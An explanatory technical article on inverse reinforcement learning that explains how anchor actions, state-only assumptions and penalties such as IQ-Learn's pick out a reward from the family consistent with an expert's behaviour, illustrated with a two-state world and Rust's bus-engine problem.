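This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who wants a policy for the same environment, because a learner trained on any reward in the family will copy the expert. It is also harmless for some purposes other than copying.

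The learner can also improve on the expert. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies for an agent with no entropy bonus, so a learner that drops the bonus will find the best policy for the true reward. In the two-state world that policy always heads for state 1, and even the odd reward (0, −1, 2, 3) leads to it. Under that reward, staying in state 1 forever is worth 4 in total, whereas leaving and then remaining in state 0 is worth 3. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study, including demonstrations from soft-optimal experts, contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

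The learner can even pursue additional goals with a shaped reward. If an engineer adds a penalty for energy use, the sum is the true reward plus the penalty, with the same shaping, so it produces the same behaviour as adding the penalty to the true reward.

All of this requires the discount factor, as well as the dynamics, to stay the same. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.1 and no entropy bonus trains on (0, −1, 2, 3), which came from shaping at γ = 0.5. If it starts in state 0, it stays there forever, because entering state 1 gives an immediate reward of −1 and the later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for it. With the true reward, the same learner would switch to state 1, because switching gives a reward of 0 and every later step there gives 1.

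The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve. Skalse and Abate note that for imitation, the inferred preferences need only help the learner, but for understanding an agent's motives, it is crucial that they are the demonstrator's real ones. Some questions about motives have different answers under different rewards in the family, such as whether the expert likes being in state 1 or merely likes going there. Other questions have the same answer under all of them. In the original environment, for example, every reward in the family gives the same difference in total discounted reward between two courses of action from the same starting state.

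Even that agreement assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that human behaviour differs measurably from data simulated with such models. If the model is wrong, the expert's true reward may not belong to the family.

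## The case that extra assumptions single out the true reward

The expert's policy determines the reward except for one number in each state, the potential c(s). An analyst who knows one suitable fact about the reward in every state can therefore work out the rest. Economists usually use an anchor action for this, whose reward they know in each state. That reward may differ between states, but analysts often assume it is zero everywhere.

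### From one known reward to all the others

Call the anchor action a₀ and its known reward g(s). The softmax rule turns the expert's action frequencies into differences between Q-values in the same state:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s).

So the analyst needs only Q(s,a₀) to get every other Q-value in the state. The soft value follows too, because V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation for the anchor gives

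Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γ E[Q(s',a₀) − log π(a₀|s')],

where the expectation is over the states that the anchor leads to. The only unknown is the anchor's Q-value, and the usual contraction argument shows that the equation has exactly one solution. The familiar subtraction, Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], then gives the reward of every action.

In the two-state world, let "stay" be the anchor, with its true rewards of 0 and 1. The expert stays with probability 0.38 in state 0 and 0.62 in state 1, and the logs of these are −0.97 and −0.47. Staying leads back to the same state, so each equation has one unknown:

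Q(0,stay) = 0 + 0.5 × (Q(0,stay) + 0.97), which gives 0.97,

Q(1,stay) = 1 + 0.5 × (Q(1,stay) + 0.47), which gives 2.47.

In state 0, switching is worth 0.5 more than staying, and in state 1 it is worth 0.5 less, so the other two Q-values are 1.47 and 1.97. All four Q-values match those computed at the start from the true reward, and subtracting the discounted values of the next states gives that reward, (0, 0, 1, 1).

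Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, prove the general result, which they credit to Magnac and Thesmar. If the expert is soft-optimal and the analyst knows the discount factor, the dynamics and the anchor's reward, only one reward fits in the states the expert can reach. Any other reward in the family would need a potential that satisfies c(s) = γ E[c(s')] along the anchor, and the only bounded function that does is zero.

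### Where an anchor comes from

The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of a bus fleet. An old engine costs more to maintain, but replacing it is expensive. Kang and colleagues simulate a version in which mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping an engine for another period has a cost equal to its mileage, and the mileage then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95.

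Replacing the engine is a plausible anchor because an analyst can find the price of a new one on an invoice, and that price doesn't depend on how worn the old one was. The full cost of keeping an old engine is harder to observe, since it might include breakdowns and annoyed passengers.

Knowing the price is enough to find the cost of maintenance. At mileage 1 the simulated manager replaces the engine 9.3% of the time, and the log of that probability is −2.38. Since replacement leads back to mileage 1, the anchor equation involves only one soft value:

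V(1) = −5 + 2.38 + 0.95 V(1), so V(1) is about −52.4.

The soft values at the other mileages follow from how often the manager replaces engines there. Their average over mileages 2 to 5, where a kept engine ends up, is −54.25. The Q-value of keeping the engine is −52.53, so the reward for keeping it is −52.53 + 0.95 × 54.25, or about −1. The analyst has recovered the true maintenance cost at mileage 1 without ever seeing it.

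Economists often set the anchor's reward to zero instead of looking up its price. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this the classical normalisation in Rust's model. If the true reward of replacement is −5 at every mileage, setting it to zero raises every recovered reward by 5, so maintenance at mileage 1 appears to have a reward of 4. This constant shift is harmless because the task never ends, but setting the anchor's reward to zero becomes a substantive assumption if its true reward varies between states.

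### Deep PQR

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) adapts the anchor method to neural networks and continuous states. It is named for the policy, Q and reward, which it estimates in that order. An imitation method first estimates the policy. A network then learns the anchor's Q-value by repeated regression on the steps where the expert took the anchor. This is easier than ordinary reinforcement learning because it evaluates a single action and doesn't have to choose among several. Another network learns the average soft value of the next state, which the reward formula subtracts.

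The method provably recovers the true reward exactly if the policy estimate is perfect and the dynamics are known. Errors in the estimated policy's log-probabilities can grow, however. With an entropy weight of 1, an error of at most ε can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ) to the average reward error, which is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 40ε at γ = 0.95. Actions the expert rarely takes are a particular problem, since the logarithm of a tiny probability is large in magnitude and hard to estimate.

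Geng and colleagues tested Deep PQR on simulated experts with five actions, states of 5 to 40 dimensions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a nonlinear reward that was zero for one action. Each method learned from 50,000 steps. Deep PQR recovered the reward more accurately than a classical maximum-entropy method, a method that assumes a linear reward, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which assumes that the reward depends only on the state. They report the errors only in plots.

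To make the comparison fair, they also adjusted the competing estimates so that the anchor's reward was zero. But they appear to have done this by subtracting the estimated anchor reward within each state, which isn't potential shaping. Suppose the true reward in the two-state world were (0, 1, 0, −1), so that the reward for staying was zero. The log of the expert's policy belongs to that reward's family, but the subtraction turns it into (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is half the true reward. A competing method could therefore recover a valid reward and still score poorly.

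The Deep PQR paper also applies its method to 11 airlines' decisions about which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, using "don't enter" as the anchor action, with its reward fixed at zero. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible. Raising the number of non-stop competitors from 5 to 9 made most airlines less likely to enter but made American more likely to, which the paper attributes to factors missing from its data. Nobody knows the airlines' true rewards, so these results test whether the learned rewards are plausible, not whether they are accurate. Fixing the reward for staying out at zero is also questionable, because staying out might hurt an airline if a rival then takes its connecting passengers.

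### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, replaces the separate policy and Q stages with a single Q-network trained on the sum of two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, as in behavioural cloning. The other is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, computed only on steps where the expert took the anchor action, because only those steps have a known reward.

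Every member of the family has the same log-likelihood loss, but only one minimises the Bellman loss. In the two-state world with "stay" as the anchor, the true Q satisfies the anchor equation exactly, while the shifted Q misses it by 0.97 in state 0 and 1.47 in state 1. With enough data, the true Q minimises both losses, so it also minimises their sum.

When transitions are random, GLADIUS trains a second network to estimate the average soft value of the next state. This network also corrects a bias in the Bellman loss. GLADIUS then computes the reward as the learned Q minus γ times the second network's output. Kang and colleagues prove that if the networks can represent the true Q, and some other assumptions hold, training converges to the true Q with a statistical error that shrinks like 1/√N for N recorded steps.

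They tested reward recovery on the simulated bus problem, with 50 to 5,000 buses observed for 100 periods each. They trained on 80% of the buses, tested on the rest, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Two of the comparison methods, including Rust's original estimator, had a large advantage because they were given the true transition probabilities and the fact that the rewards were linear in mileage. The table shows the average percentage error of the recovered reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. SAmQ, which groups similar states together, ran out of memory on the largest datasets.

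| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's estimator | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 81% | 114% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 72% | 113% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | – | 46% | 119% |

GLADIUS matched or beat Rust's estimator without its advantages, but this is partly because of how the test records are weighted. Replacements make up 43% of the test records with 1,000 buses, and keeping an engine at mileage 1 makes up another 40%. GLADIUS estimates the replacement reward within 0.02 of −5 at every mileage, even those with few records, as we'd expect if replacement was the anchor. In that case, the method was given the correct reward for 43% of the test records.

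Its estimates are much worse for situations the expert rarely meets. The next table gives the recovered reward for keeping an engine at four mileages. The records from the 1,000-bus test contain 7,994 decisions to keep the engine at mileage 1, but 8 at mileage 7 and none at mileage 10.

| Mileage | True reward | GLADIUS, 50 buses | GLADIUS, 1,000 buses | Rust's estimator, 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
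| 1 | −1 | −1.07 | −1.00 | −1.01 |
| 5 | −5 | −4.88 | −4.97 | −5.06 |
| 7 | −7 | −8.41 | −6.77 | −7.08 |
| 10 | −10 | −13.68 | −9.36 | −10.12 |

Rust's estimator does better at high mileage because it assumes the reward is linear in mileage and can extrapolate. An anchor picks out one reward from those that fit the data, but it can't replace missing data.

IQ-Learn did worse than a reward of zero everywhere, which would have an error of exactly 100%, and a hundred times more data didn't help. We'd expect this if most of the error comes from the choice of representative and not from sampling. Adding irrelevant state variables increased the error. With 100 of them and 1,000 buses, it was 321% for IQ-Learn and 11% for GLADIUS.

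However, GLADIUS had the anchor's reward and IQ-Learn didn't, so the test doesn't show that IQ-Learn learned a bad policy. On three standard control tasks that only required imitation, the methods did about equally well. For example, with ten demonstrations on LunarLander, IQ-Learn reached 105% of the expert's score, GLADIUS 104% and behavioural cloning 107%.

Kang and colleagues blame IQ-Learn's poor reward on its Q-function, which they say may not satisfy the Bellman equation. Every Q-function satisfies that equation for the reward computed from it, so they must mean that IQ-Learn's Q-function may not satisfy it for the expert's own reward. An analyst could correct this by keeping only IQ-Learn's policy and applying the anchor equation to it. The resulting reward would still contain any error in the policy, including the distortion from the penalty, but the comparison would be fairer.

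### A known average instead of a known action

Some problems have no action with a known reward, and in others the expert hardly ever takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the anchor with a weaker requirement, that the analyst knows some weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The analyst chooses the weights μ, which add up to 1 in each state. Putting all the weight on one action in each state makes that action an ordinary anchor, and the action can differ between states. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

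The paper's method, GenPQR, first estimates the expert's policy. It then uses standard regression methods to evaluate an imaginary agent that follows μ and receives the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). The agent's value in each state is minus the expert's soft value, the missing level. In the two-state world, with equal weights and the true averages of 0 and 1, the agent's Q-values are (−1.95, −1.95, −2.95, −2.95). GenPQR subtracts the average within each state and adds g, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1).

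Averages can come from data that don't record actions. Suppose one dataset shows how physicians treat patients, and another records only patients' conditions and outcomes under the same usual care. The average outcome for each condition is then the average reward under the physicians' own policy, so the analyst can use that policy as μ. This works only if the physicians were pursuing only the recorded outcome. If they also cared about cost or side effects, g would be wrong.

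In the paper's experiments, GenPQR was more stable than Deep PQR when the expert rarely took the anchor action or there were many actions, because Deep PQR learns its Q-values only from the steps where the expert took the anchor action. In a test with 20 actions, using a separate sample of outcomes as well as the behaviour gave better rewards than using anchor methods with the behaviour alone.

### When the assumption is wrong

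The identification results depend on the analyst's extra fact being true, and the expert's behaviour can't show whether it is. Kang and colleagues point out that the optimal policy stays the same whichever action is the anchor and whatever reward the analyst gives it. The table shows how wrong the recovered reward can be in the two-state world. Each assumption leads to a reward under which the expert still goes to state 1 with probability 0.62. The correlations with the true reward weight the four state-action pairs equally.

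| Assumption | Recovered reward | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" pays 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 (true) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| "Stay" pays 0 in both states | (0, 1, 0, −1) | −0.71 |
| "Switch" pays 0 in both states | (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0) | 0.71 |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 0 |

The three wrong assumptions look equally harmless, and each is off by the same amount because it treats a reward of 1 in state 1 as 0. But the resulting correlations are −0.71, 0.71 and 0.

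The effect of a wrong anchor reward depends on which states the anchor action leads to. If the assumed anchor reward is wrong by e(s), the recovered reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, where c(s) is the discounted sum of the errors an agent would meet by always taking the anchor action. If the anchor is "stay", the error of −1 in state 1 repeats at every step and adds up to −2, whereas if it is "switch", the agent meets the error only every other step. At γ = 0.95, an error of 1 at every step adds up to 20. If the error is the same in every state, c is constant and all the rewards shift equally, as in the bus example.

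The analyst also has to know the discount factor and the entropy weight. Geng and colleagues prove that with a zero-reward anchor, the recovered reward is proportional to the assumed weight. Assuming a weight of 1 when the true weight is 0.1 therefore makes every reward ten times too large, but doesn't change the correlation with the true reward. When they assumed a discount factor of 0.9 for an expert whose true factor was 0, Deep PQR did worse than the classical method that treats Q as the reward.

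The Deep PQR paper also tests a wrong anchor. The true reward depended only on a ten-dimensional state, but the test treated the reward of one randomly chosen action as zero. Deep PQR lost its advantage, and AIRL, which correctly assumed that the reward depended only on the state, recovered the reward best.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL assumes that every action in a given state earns the same immediate reward, so the expert prefers one action to another only because of where it leads. This assumption doesn't require the analyst to supply any numbers. It would suit a task such as reaching a location, where only the location matters.

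If two state-only rewards explain the same behaviour, they differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s')] for some potential c. This difference must be the same for every action in a state, so the average of c over next states can't depend on the action. In the two-state world, staying in state 0 gives a next-state potential of c(0) and switching gives c(1), so c(0) = c(1). A constant potential k adds 0.5k to every reward, so the only state-only rewards that fit are (x, x, 1 + x, 1 + x) for some number x. The expert's behaviour therefore fixes the gap of 1 between the two states and leaves only a constant unknown.

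Unlike a wrong anchor, a false state-only assumption can be detected from the data. Both states in this world offer the same two destinations, so under a state-only reward the expert must go to state 1 with the same probability from each. If the true reward were (0, −0.5, 1, 0.5), so that switching states lowers the reward by 0.5, the expert would go to state 1 with probability 0.52 from state 0 and 0.74 from state 1, which no state-only reward can produce.

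Garg and colleagues propose a state-only version of IQ-Learn's objective, which averages the recovered reward over actions drawn from the learned policy instead of the expert's actions. It can therefore be used when only the expert's states were recorded. But averaging over actions doesn't force the actions to have equal rewards. Before the penalty, the true Q and the shifted Q score the same on this objective, because both have the expert's policy. The shifted Q's average reward is −0.66 in both states, so the difference between the states disappears.

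AIRL builds the assumption into the form of the reward. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced it in 2017, in search of rewards that keep working when the dynamics change. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and at the optimum the classifier's score equals the log-probability of the expert's action. AIRL writes the score as the sum of a reward R(s) and a shaping term:

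R(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

When transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft Bellman equation gives log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). So R = r and h = V is one solution of log π(a|s) = R(s) + γh(s') − h(s). For any other solution, let d = h − V. Subtracting the two equations gives R(s) − r(s) = d(s) − γd(s'). The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so d must be equal at all the states the agent can reach in one step from s.

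Fu and colleagues' other condition, decomposability, requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When the condition holds, d is the same everywhere and R equals the true reward plus a constant. The two-state world meets the condition because the agent can reach both states in one step from state 0.

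The condition fails in a world that alternates between day states and night states whatever the agent does. No state can lead to both a day state and a night state, so d can have one value by day and another by night. At γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 0.5 from every night-time reward doesn't change behaviour, so a state-only method can't identify which version is true.

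Random transitions cause the same problem for AIRL as for the transition form. AIRL's score depends on the observed next state, but an action's log-probability can't, so setting h = V no longer makes the two match. The state-only assumption can still determine the reward in a random environment if a method uses the average next-state value, but AIRL's guarantee doesn't cover random environments.

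None of this holds when the reward depends on actions. Rust's manager pays either to replace an engine or to maintain the old one, and a reward based only on mileage can't represent that choice. In Geng and colleagues' main experiments, where the reward depended on actions and transitions could be random, AIRL's rewards were inaccurate even after the adjustment at the anchor.

The failure can also go unnoticed. Suppose the expert doesn't care which state it is in, but enjoys switching into state 1 and dislikes switching out, so its true reward is (0, 1, 0, −1). It goes to state 1 with probability 0.62 from both states, as it would under (0, 0, 1, 1). A state-only method would fit this behaviour perfectly and return (0, 0, 1, 1) plus a constant, whose correlation with the true reward is −0.71.

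## What the penalty, the samples and the network add to the reward

IQ-Learn uses no anchor action and doesn't require the reward to depend only on the state, so its penalty determines which reward it selects from the family. For the squared penalty, this reward has a simple formula, but the formula assumes exact averages and a perfect Q-function, and real training adds errors.

### The formula for the penalised reward

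Hold the learner's policy fixed and look for the reward that maximises the objective. Each state-action pair contributes

ρ_E (r − r²/(4α)) − ρ r,

where ρ is the learner's occupancy and, as before, a larger α means a weaker penalty. (In one table, Garg and colleagues write the same penalty as αr², where a larger α means a stronger one.) The contribution is largest where its slope in r is zero, which happens when ρ_E (1 − r/(2α)) = ρ. Solving for r gives

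r = 2α (1 − ρ/ρ_E).

At the optimum, the reward is positive for things the imitator does less often than the expert, negative for things it does more often, and zero for things both do equally often. It never exceeds 2α, but it has no lower limit.

This reward always averages to zero over the expert's data, because the average equals 2α times the difference between the sums of ρ_E and ρ, and both occupancies sum to 1. The average is therefore zero whether the expert's true reward is positive or negative at every step.

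### The part played by the entropy weight

The formula raises a puzzle. If the imitator copied the expert perfectly, the reward would be zero everywhere, and an agent with a zero reward chooses at random. The entropy bonus resolves this. Substituting the formula back into the objective leaves the imitator minimising

α Σ ρ_E (1 − ρ/ρ_E)² − λ H(π),

where λ is the entropy weight, which has been 1 so far. The sum is the χ² divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two occupancies. The entropy term pulls the imitator towards random choice and the divergence pulls it back towards the expert. They balance at a policy slightly more random than the expert's, and the remaining mismatch, multiplied by 2α, is the reward. Without the entropy term, the imitator would match the expert exactly and the recovered reward would be zero.

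The two-state world is an example of this balance. Suppose the expert starts in state 0 with probability 0.38 and in state 1 with probability 0.62. These are also its probabilities of being in each state at every later step, which simplifies the arithmetic. With λ = 1, solving for the reward and the policy together gives the following.

| α | Recovered reward | Imitator's chance of heading for state 1 |
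|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.08, 0.01, 0.04, −0.03) | 0.53 from state 0, 0.52 from state 1 |
| 1 | (−0.27, 0.02, 0.16, −0.12) | 0.59 from both |
| vanishing penalty (α → ∞) | (−0.37, 0.03, 0.23, −0.17) | 0.62 from both, like the expert |

Dividing the whole objective by the entropy weight λ shows that r/λ depends only on α/λ. A small entropy weight therefore acts like a weak penalty and also shrinks every reward in proportion to the weight. Garg and colleagues used entropy weights of 0.01 for simulated robots and 0.0001 for Atari games. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.01, the imitator's occupancies in the two-state world would be within about 0.2% of the expert's, but the largest recovered reward would be about 0.002 instead of the true 1.

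Garg and colleagues tuned the entropy weight for each kind of environment, and say that the scalar factors in front of the divergences only rescale this weight and can be ignored in practice. That is reasonable for imitation, but less so for interpreting the reward's size, which comes from a setting the analyst chose because the imitator scored well with it.

### The smallest reward that fits

As the penalty vanishes, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/α, and 2α times the mismatch approaches a fixed reward. This reward belongs to the family of rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. Only the penalty distinguishes between these rewards, so the limit is the one with the smallest average square over the expert's data.

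In the two-state world, a potential with values c(0) and c(1) turns the true reward into

(0.5c(0), c(0) − 0.5c(1), 1 + 0.5c(1), 1 + c(1) − 0.5c(0)).

The expert spends 0.143, 0.235, 0.387 and 0.235 of its time on these four moves. Minimising the sum of squares weighted by these shares gives c(0) ≈ −0.75 and c(1) ≈ −1.55, which produce the reward in the last row of the table. That reward has an average square of 0.05, compared with 0.62 for the true reward and 0.16 for (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

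The recovered reward is a poor guide to what the expert likes. It is −0.17 for leaving state 1, where the true reward is 1. Heading for state 1 is worth 0.5 more than heading for state 0. Under the true reward, all of that advantage comes from future rewards, because both actions in a state have the same immediate reward. Under the recovered reward, 0.4 of the advantage is immediate and only 0.1 comes from being in a better state afterwards. The penalty is smaller when immediate rewards explain the preference, because explaining it through future rewards requires large rewards in the states the expert visits most.

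The choice also depends on where the recordings begin, because the discounted occupancy gives more weight to early steps. For the same expert, the smallest reward is (−0.31, 0.08, 0.30, −0.10) if every recording starts in state 0 and (−0.45, −0.09, 0.19, −0.17) if every recording starts in state 1.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) deliberately choose the smallest reward. They estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, multiply its logarithm by the entropy weight to get one valid reward, then add the potential shaping that minimizes the reward's average square. They weight states by how often the expert visits them in the long run, so the result doesn't depend on where the recordings start. In the two-state world with starting probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, the discounted and long-run weights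 coincide, and the paper's method also gives the reward (−0.37, 0.03, 0.23, −0.17).

They describe this reward as a "canonical representative" of the family and don't claim that it is the expert's. This weaker claim lets them prove guarantees for finite data, assuming that the expert's record settles quickly into its long-run pattern and that every action has at least some minimum probability. If the dynamics are known exactly, the squared error of the reward is at most a modest multiple of the error in the estimated policy. The squared error falls roughly like N^(−2β/(d+2β)), where N is the number of recorded steps, d is the dimension of the state and β measures how smoothly Q varies with the state. With ten dimensions and β = 1 the exponent is −1/6, so halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for estimating a reward whose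 shaping is fixed in advance, which suggests that a different estimator wouldn't do much better.

A penalty on the reward's size can provide little more than a well-defined target and a known rate at which the estimate approaches it. More data only brings the estimate closer to that target, which is still the smallest reward.

### Other penalties, other rewards

Garg and colleagues list several divergences that can replace χ², each with its own reward formula. One version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a reward of ρ_E/ρ, and the reverse version gives −(1 + log(ρ/ρ_E)). An imitator that matches the expert exactly would get a reward of 1 at every step under the first and −1 at every step under the second. These constants come from the choice of divergence rather than from the expert, and they matter only in a task that can end, where the first gives a learner a reason to keep going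 and the second a reason to stop.

The squared penalty has a different problem, which is that it can leave the reward with no lower limit. If the learner sometimes does something that never appears in the expert's data, ρ_E is zero there, so the penalty doesn't apply and the objective keeps improving as the reward goes to minus infinity. This is normal with finite data, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. Garg and colleagues stabilised their experiments on simulated robots by also penalising rewards on the learner's own steps, which their theory doesn't cover.

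*LS-IQ* analyses this version. If half of the penalty falls on the expert's steps and half on the learner's, each state-action pair contributes (ρ_E − ρ) r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ) r², where c is the penalty's strength, and the best reward is

r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ).

This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. It equals 1/c for things only the expert does and −1/c for things only the learner does.

Completing the square shows that maximising the objective is equivalent to pushing the recovered reward towards 1/c on the expert's steps and towards −1/c on the learner's, with an added entropy term. The learner therefore faces something close to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed positive reward for expert steps and a fixed negative reward for its own. The constant c, which does not depend on the expert's preferences, sets the size of the rewards and therefore of Q.

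Penalising the learner's steps makes the penalty depend on the learner's policy, so the best policy is soft-optimal for r + (c/2)r² rather than for r. The extra term can be as large as half the biggest reward. LS-IQ can train an additional network to account for it. In the ablations this network made little difference to the imitator's score, but a new agent trained on r alone optimises a slightly different reward from the one the imitator optimised.

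LS-IQ also replaces the moving target for Q on expert steps with a fixed one, 1/(c(1 − γ)), the value of receiving a reward of 1/c forever. The paper acknowledges that this biases Q towards the expert's data and that the new objective isn't strictly equivalent to the old one, but the change improved the imitators considerably. The fixed target would also make the recovered reward nearly useless as a description of the expert. If Q reached its target everywhere along the expert's path, subtracting the discounted value of the next state would leave exactly 1/c at every step, so the reward would only mark which steps the expert took.

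RIZE, a 2025 method, also pushes rewards towards targets but adapts the targets during training, so the limits on the reward move too. This makes the method more flexible for imitation, but the size of the reward still comes from the training procedure.

SPRINQL, a 2024 method for demonstrators of several skill levels, penalises the recovered reward's distance from a reference reward, whereas IQ-Learn penalises its distance from zero. The reference is higher for the steps of better demonstrators, which adds information that a single expert's behaviour doesn't contain. If the reference were in the family, the method would return it unchanged as the penalty shrank to zero, so it would recover the true reward if that were the reference. A ranking of demonstrators is much cruder than the true reward, and the result can only be as good as the reference.

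### The end of an episode

Many tasks end when the agent fails or finishes. IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to the state after the end, so the recovered reward for the last step is just Q. *LS-IQ* argues that zero is the wrong value for that state.

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the targets are 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's. If a robot keeps walking badly forever, its Q-value approaches −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If it falls over and the episode ends, IQ-Learn's rule pushes the Q-value of the final step towards −1. Falling over therefore gets a much higher value than continuing to walk badly, so the learner has little reason to avoid it.

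LS-IQ assumes that the target reward continues after an episode ends. The state after an expert's final step therefore has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the state after a learner's final step has a value of −100. The Q-value of the step that causes a fall then moves toward −100, which removes the advantage of falling.

The paper tests the change on a toy task in which a point must reach a goal in the middle of a square and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden zone. The expert never enters the zone. With IQ-Learn's rule the agent failed to reach the goal consistently, and with the corrected rule it succeeded. On simulated robots, a variant of IQ-Learn did badly on Walker, Hopper and the humanoid Atlas, which all fall easily. The paper offers the same cause as a hypothesis.

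A Q-value of 100 on an expert's final step gives a reward of 100 under IQ-Learn's rule, but 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 under the corrected rule. The corrected rule also assigns different values to the same end state in the expert's data and the learner's data. If both take the same final step, its recovered reward differs by 198 between the two records, even with the same Q. This does not harm the training of an imitator, but the result is no longer a single reward function that could be given to another learner.

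### Squaring a single sample

The formulas so far use the average soft value over all possible next states, but recorded behaviour usually includes only one next state per step. The transition form is the natural substitute, and Kang points out that it works unless it is squared.

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the transition form, this gives

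E[(Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s'))²] = r_Q(s,a)² + γ² Var(V_Q(s')).

The squared penalty should contain only the first term on the right. The second is zero in a deterministic environment and positive whenever the next states differ in value. Collecting more data doesn't remove it, because the sample average converges to a value that includes it.

In the earlier example, an action with a true reward of 0 leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the soft values of those states are 1.95 and 2.95. The variance of the next soft value is 0.25. Multiplied by γ² = 0.25, this makes the penalty the same as for a squared reward of 0.0625. The extra term is small because γ is 0.5 and the values are close together. At γ = 0.99, with two equally likely next states whose values differ by 10, it is 24.5. If the squared rewards are at most 1, the penalty would then mostly be a penalty on uncertainty about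 the next state's value.

The algorithm can lower the extra term by making the possible next states more equal in value, so it favors representatives whose soft values are closer together. If all soft values were equal, the recovered reward would be the myopic reward plus a constant. In a slippery version of the two-state world, where each action leads to the wrong state 20% of the time, the true soft values differ by 1. The smallest reward has soft values that differ by 0.08, and squaring single samples reduces this difference to 0.07. The effect is mild here, but it grows with γ and with the amount of randomness.

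Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their residuals is an unbiased estimate of the squared average residual. This double sampling requires a simulator that can return to the same state. Without one, a method has to learn the average next value separately, as GLADIUS does with its second network. The equations for Belomestny and colleagues' smallest reward also have no unbiased estimate from a single recorded step, so their practical algorithm tracks the missing averages with auxiliary variables that update faster than the main ones.

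### Where the expert never went

A penalty averaged over the expert's data has no influence elsewhere. *LS-IQ* notes that the best reward is arbitrary where neither the expert nor the learner goes, since changing it there doesn't affect the objective. A table would keep its starting values for those entries, while a neural network gives them whatever values it produces after fitting other inputs.

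The expert data can be very sparse. In their experiments without access to the environment, Garg and colleagues used between 1 and 15 demonstrations, and in two of the three tasks they kept only every 20th step. At that rate, a single 500-step demonstration would leave 25 examples. The network computes a reward for every state and action it is given, and its output doesn't show which rewards are based on those examples.

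Learning in the environment improves behaviour because the learner visits new states and learns to return from them. Garg and colleagues show this with a three-state task of 100 steps. The single demonstration does not include the third state, but a random transition sends the learner there half the time. Behavioural cloning has no example to copy in that state and scores 54 out of 100. IQ-Learn learns the action that leads back to the demonstrated states and scores 100.

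The full score means that the action leading back has a true reward of 1. Under the LS-IQ formula, its recovered reward is −1/c, the lowest possible, because the expert's data don't contain the action and the learner takes it often. The learner still takes it because of the states that follow. This recovered reward can therefore guide good behaviour in a state while being as wrong as possible about that state.

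A related difficulty is that IQ-Learn's objective subtracts the average soft value of the starting states, and a few demonstrations contain only a few of these states. Garg and colleagues found that the network overfitted, in effect changing Q at those particular states. They replaced the term with the equivalent average of V(s) − γV(s') over all the sampled steps, which made training more stable. However, *LS-IQ* points out that a demonstration of an endless task that stops at an arbitrary moment still doesn't fix the overall level of Q, which makes training noisier.

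### Subtracting two large numbers

Even with plentiful data, the network's Q will be slightly wrong, and a small relative error in Q can become a large relative error in the reward. Q adds up rewards over a long future, so the algorithm computes the one-step reward, a small number, by subtracting one large number from another.

If rewards lie between −R and R, then without the entropy bonus Q can be as large as R/(1 − γ), which is 100R at γ = 0.99. An error of 1% of that maximum is R, the size of the largest reward. Kang proves that the soft value never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values it is computed from. So if every Q-value is within ε of its true value, the soft value of the next state is too, and the reward is within (1 + γ)ε. A 1% error in Q (ε = R) can therefore produce a reward error of up to 1.99R, about twice the largest reward. The entropy bonus makes the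 scale of Q larger still. With two actions, R = 1 and an entropy weight of 1, Garg and colleagues' bound on Q is about 169 at γ = 0.99.

This is a worst case, which requires Q to be too high by R for the current state and action and the next soft value to be too low by R, or the reverse. If every Q-value is instead too high by R, every soft value is too high by R too, and the reward is off by only (1 − γ)R, or 0.01R. Errors of the same size in Q can thus produce reward errors that differ by a factor of 199.

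Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Consecutive states of a simulated robot are nearly identical inputs to a network, so its errors on them are likely to be similar, and much of the error cancels. The errors are less likely to cancel when the state changes abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground or a ball bounces off a paddle. The true reward may also change at those moments.

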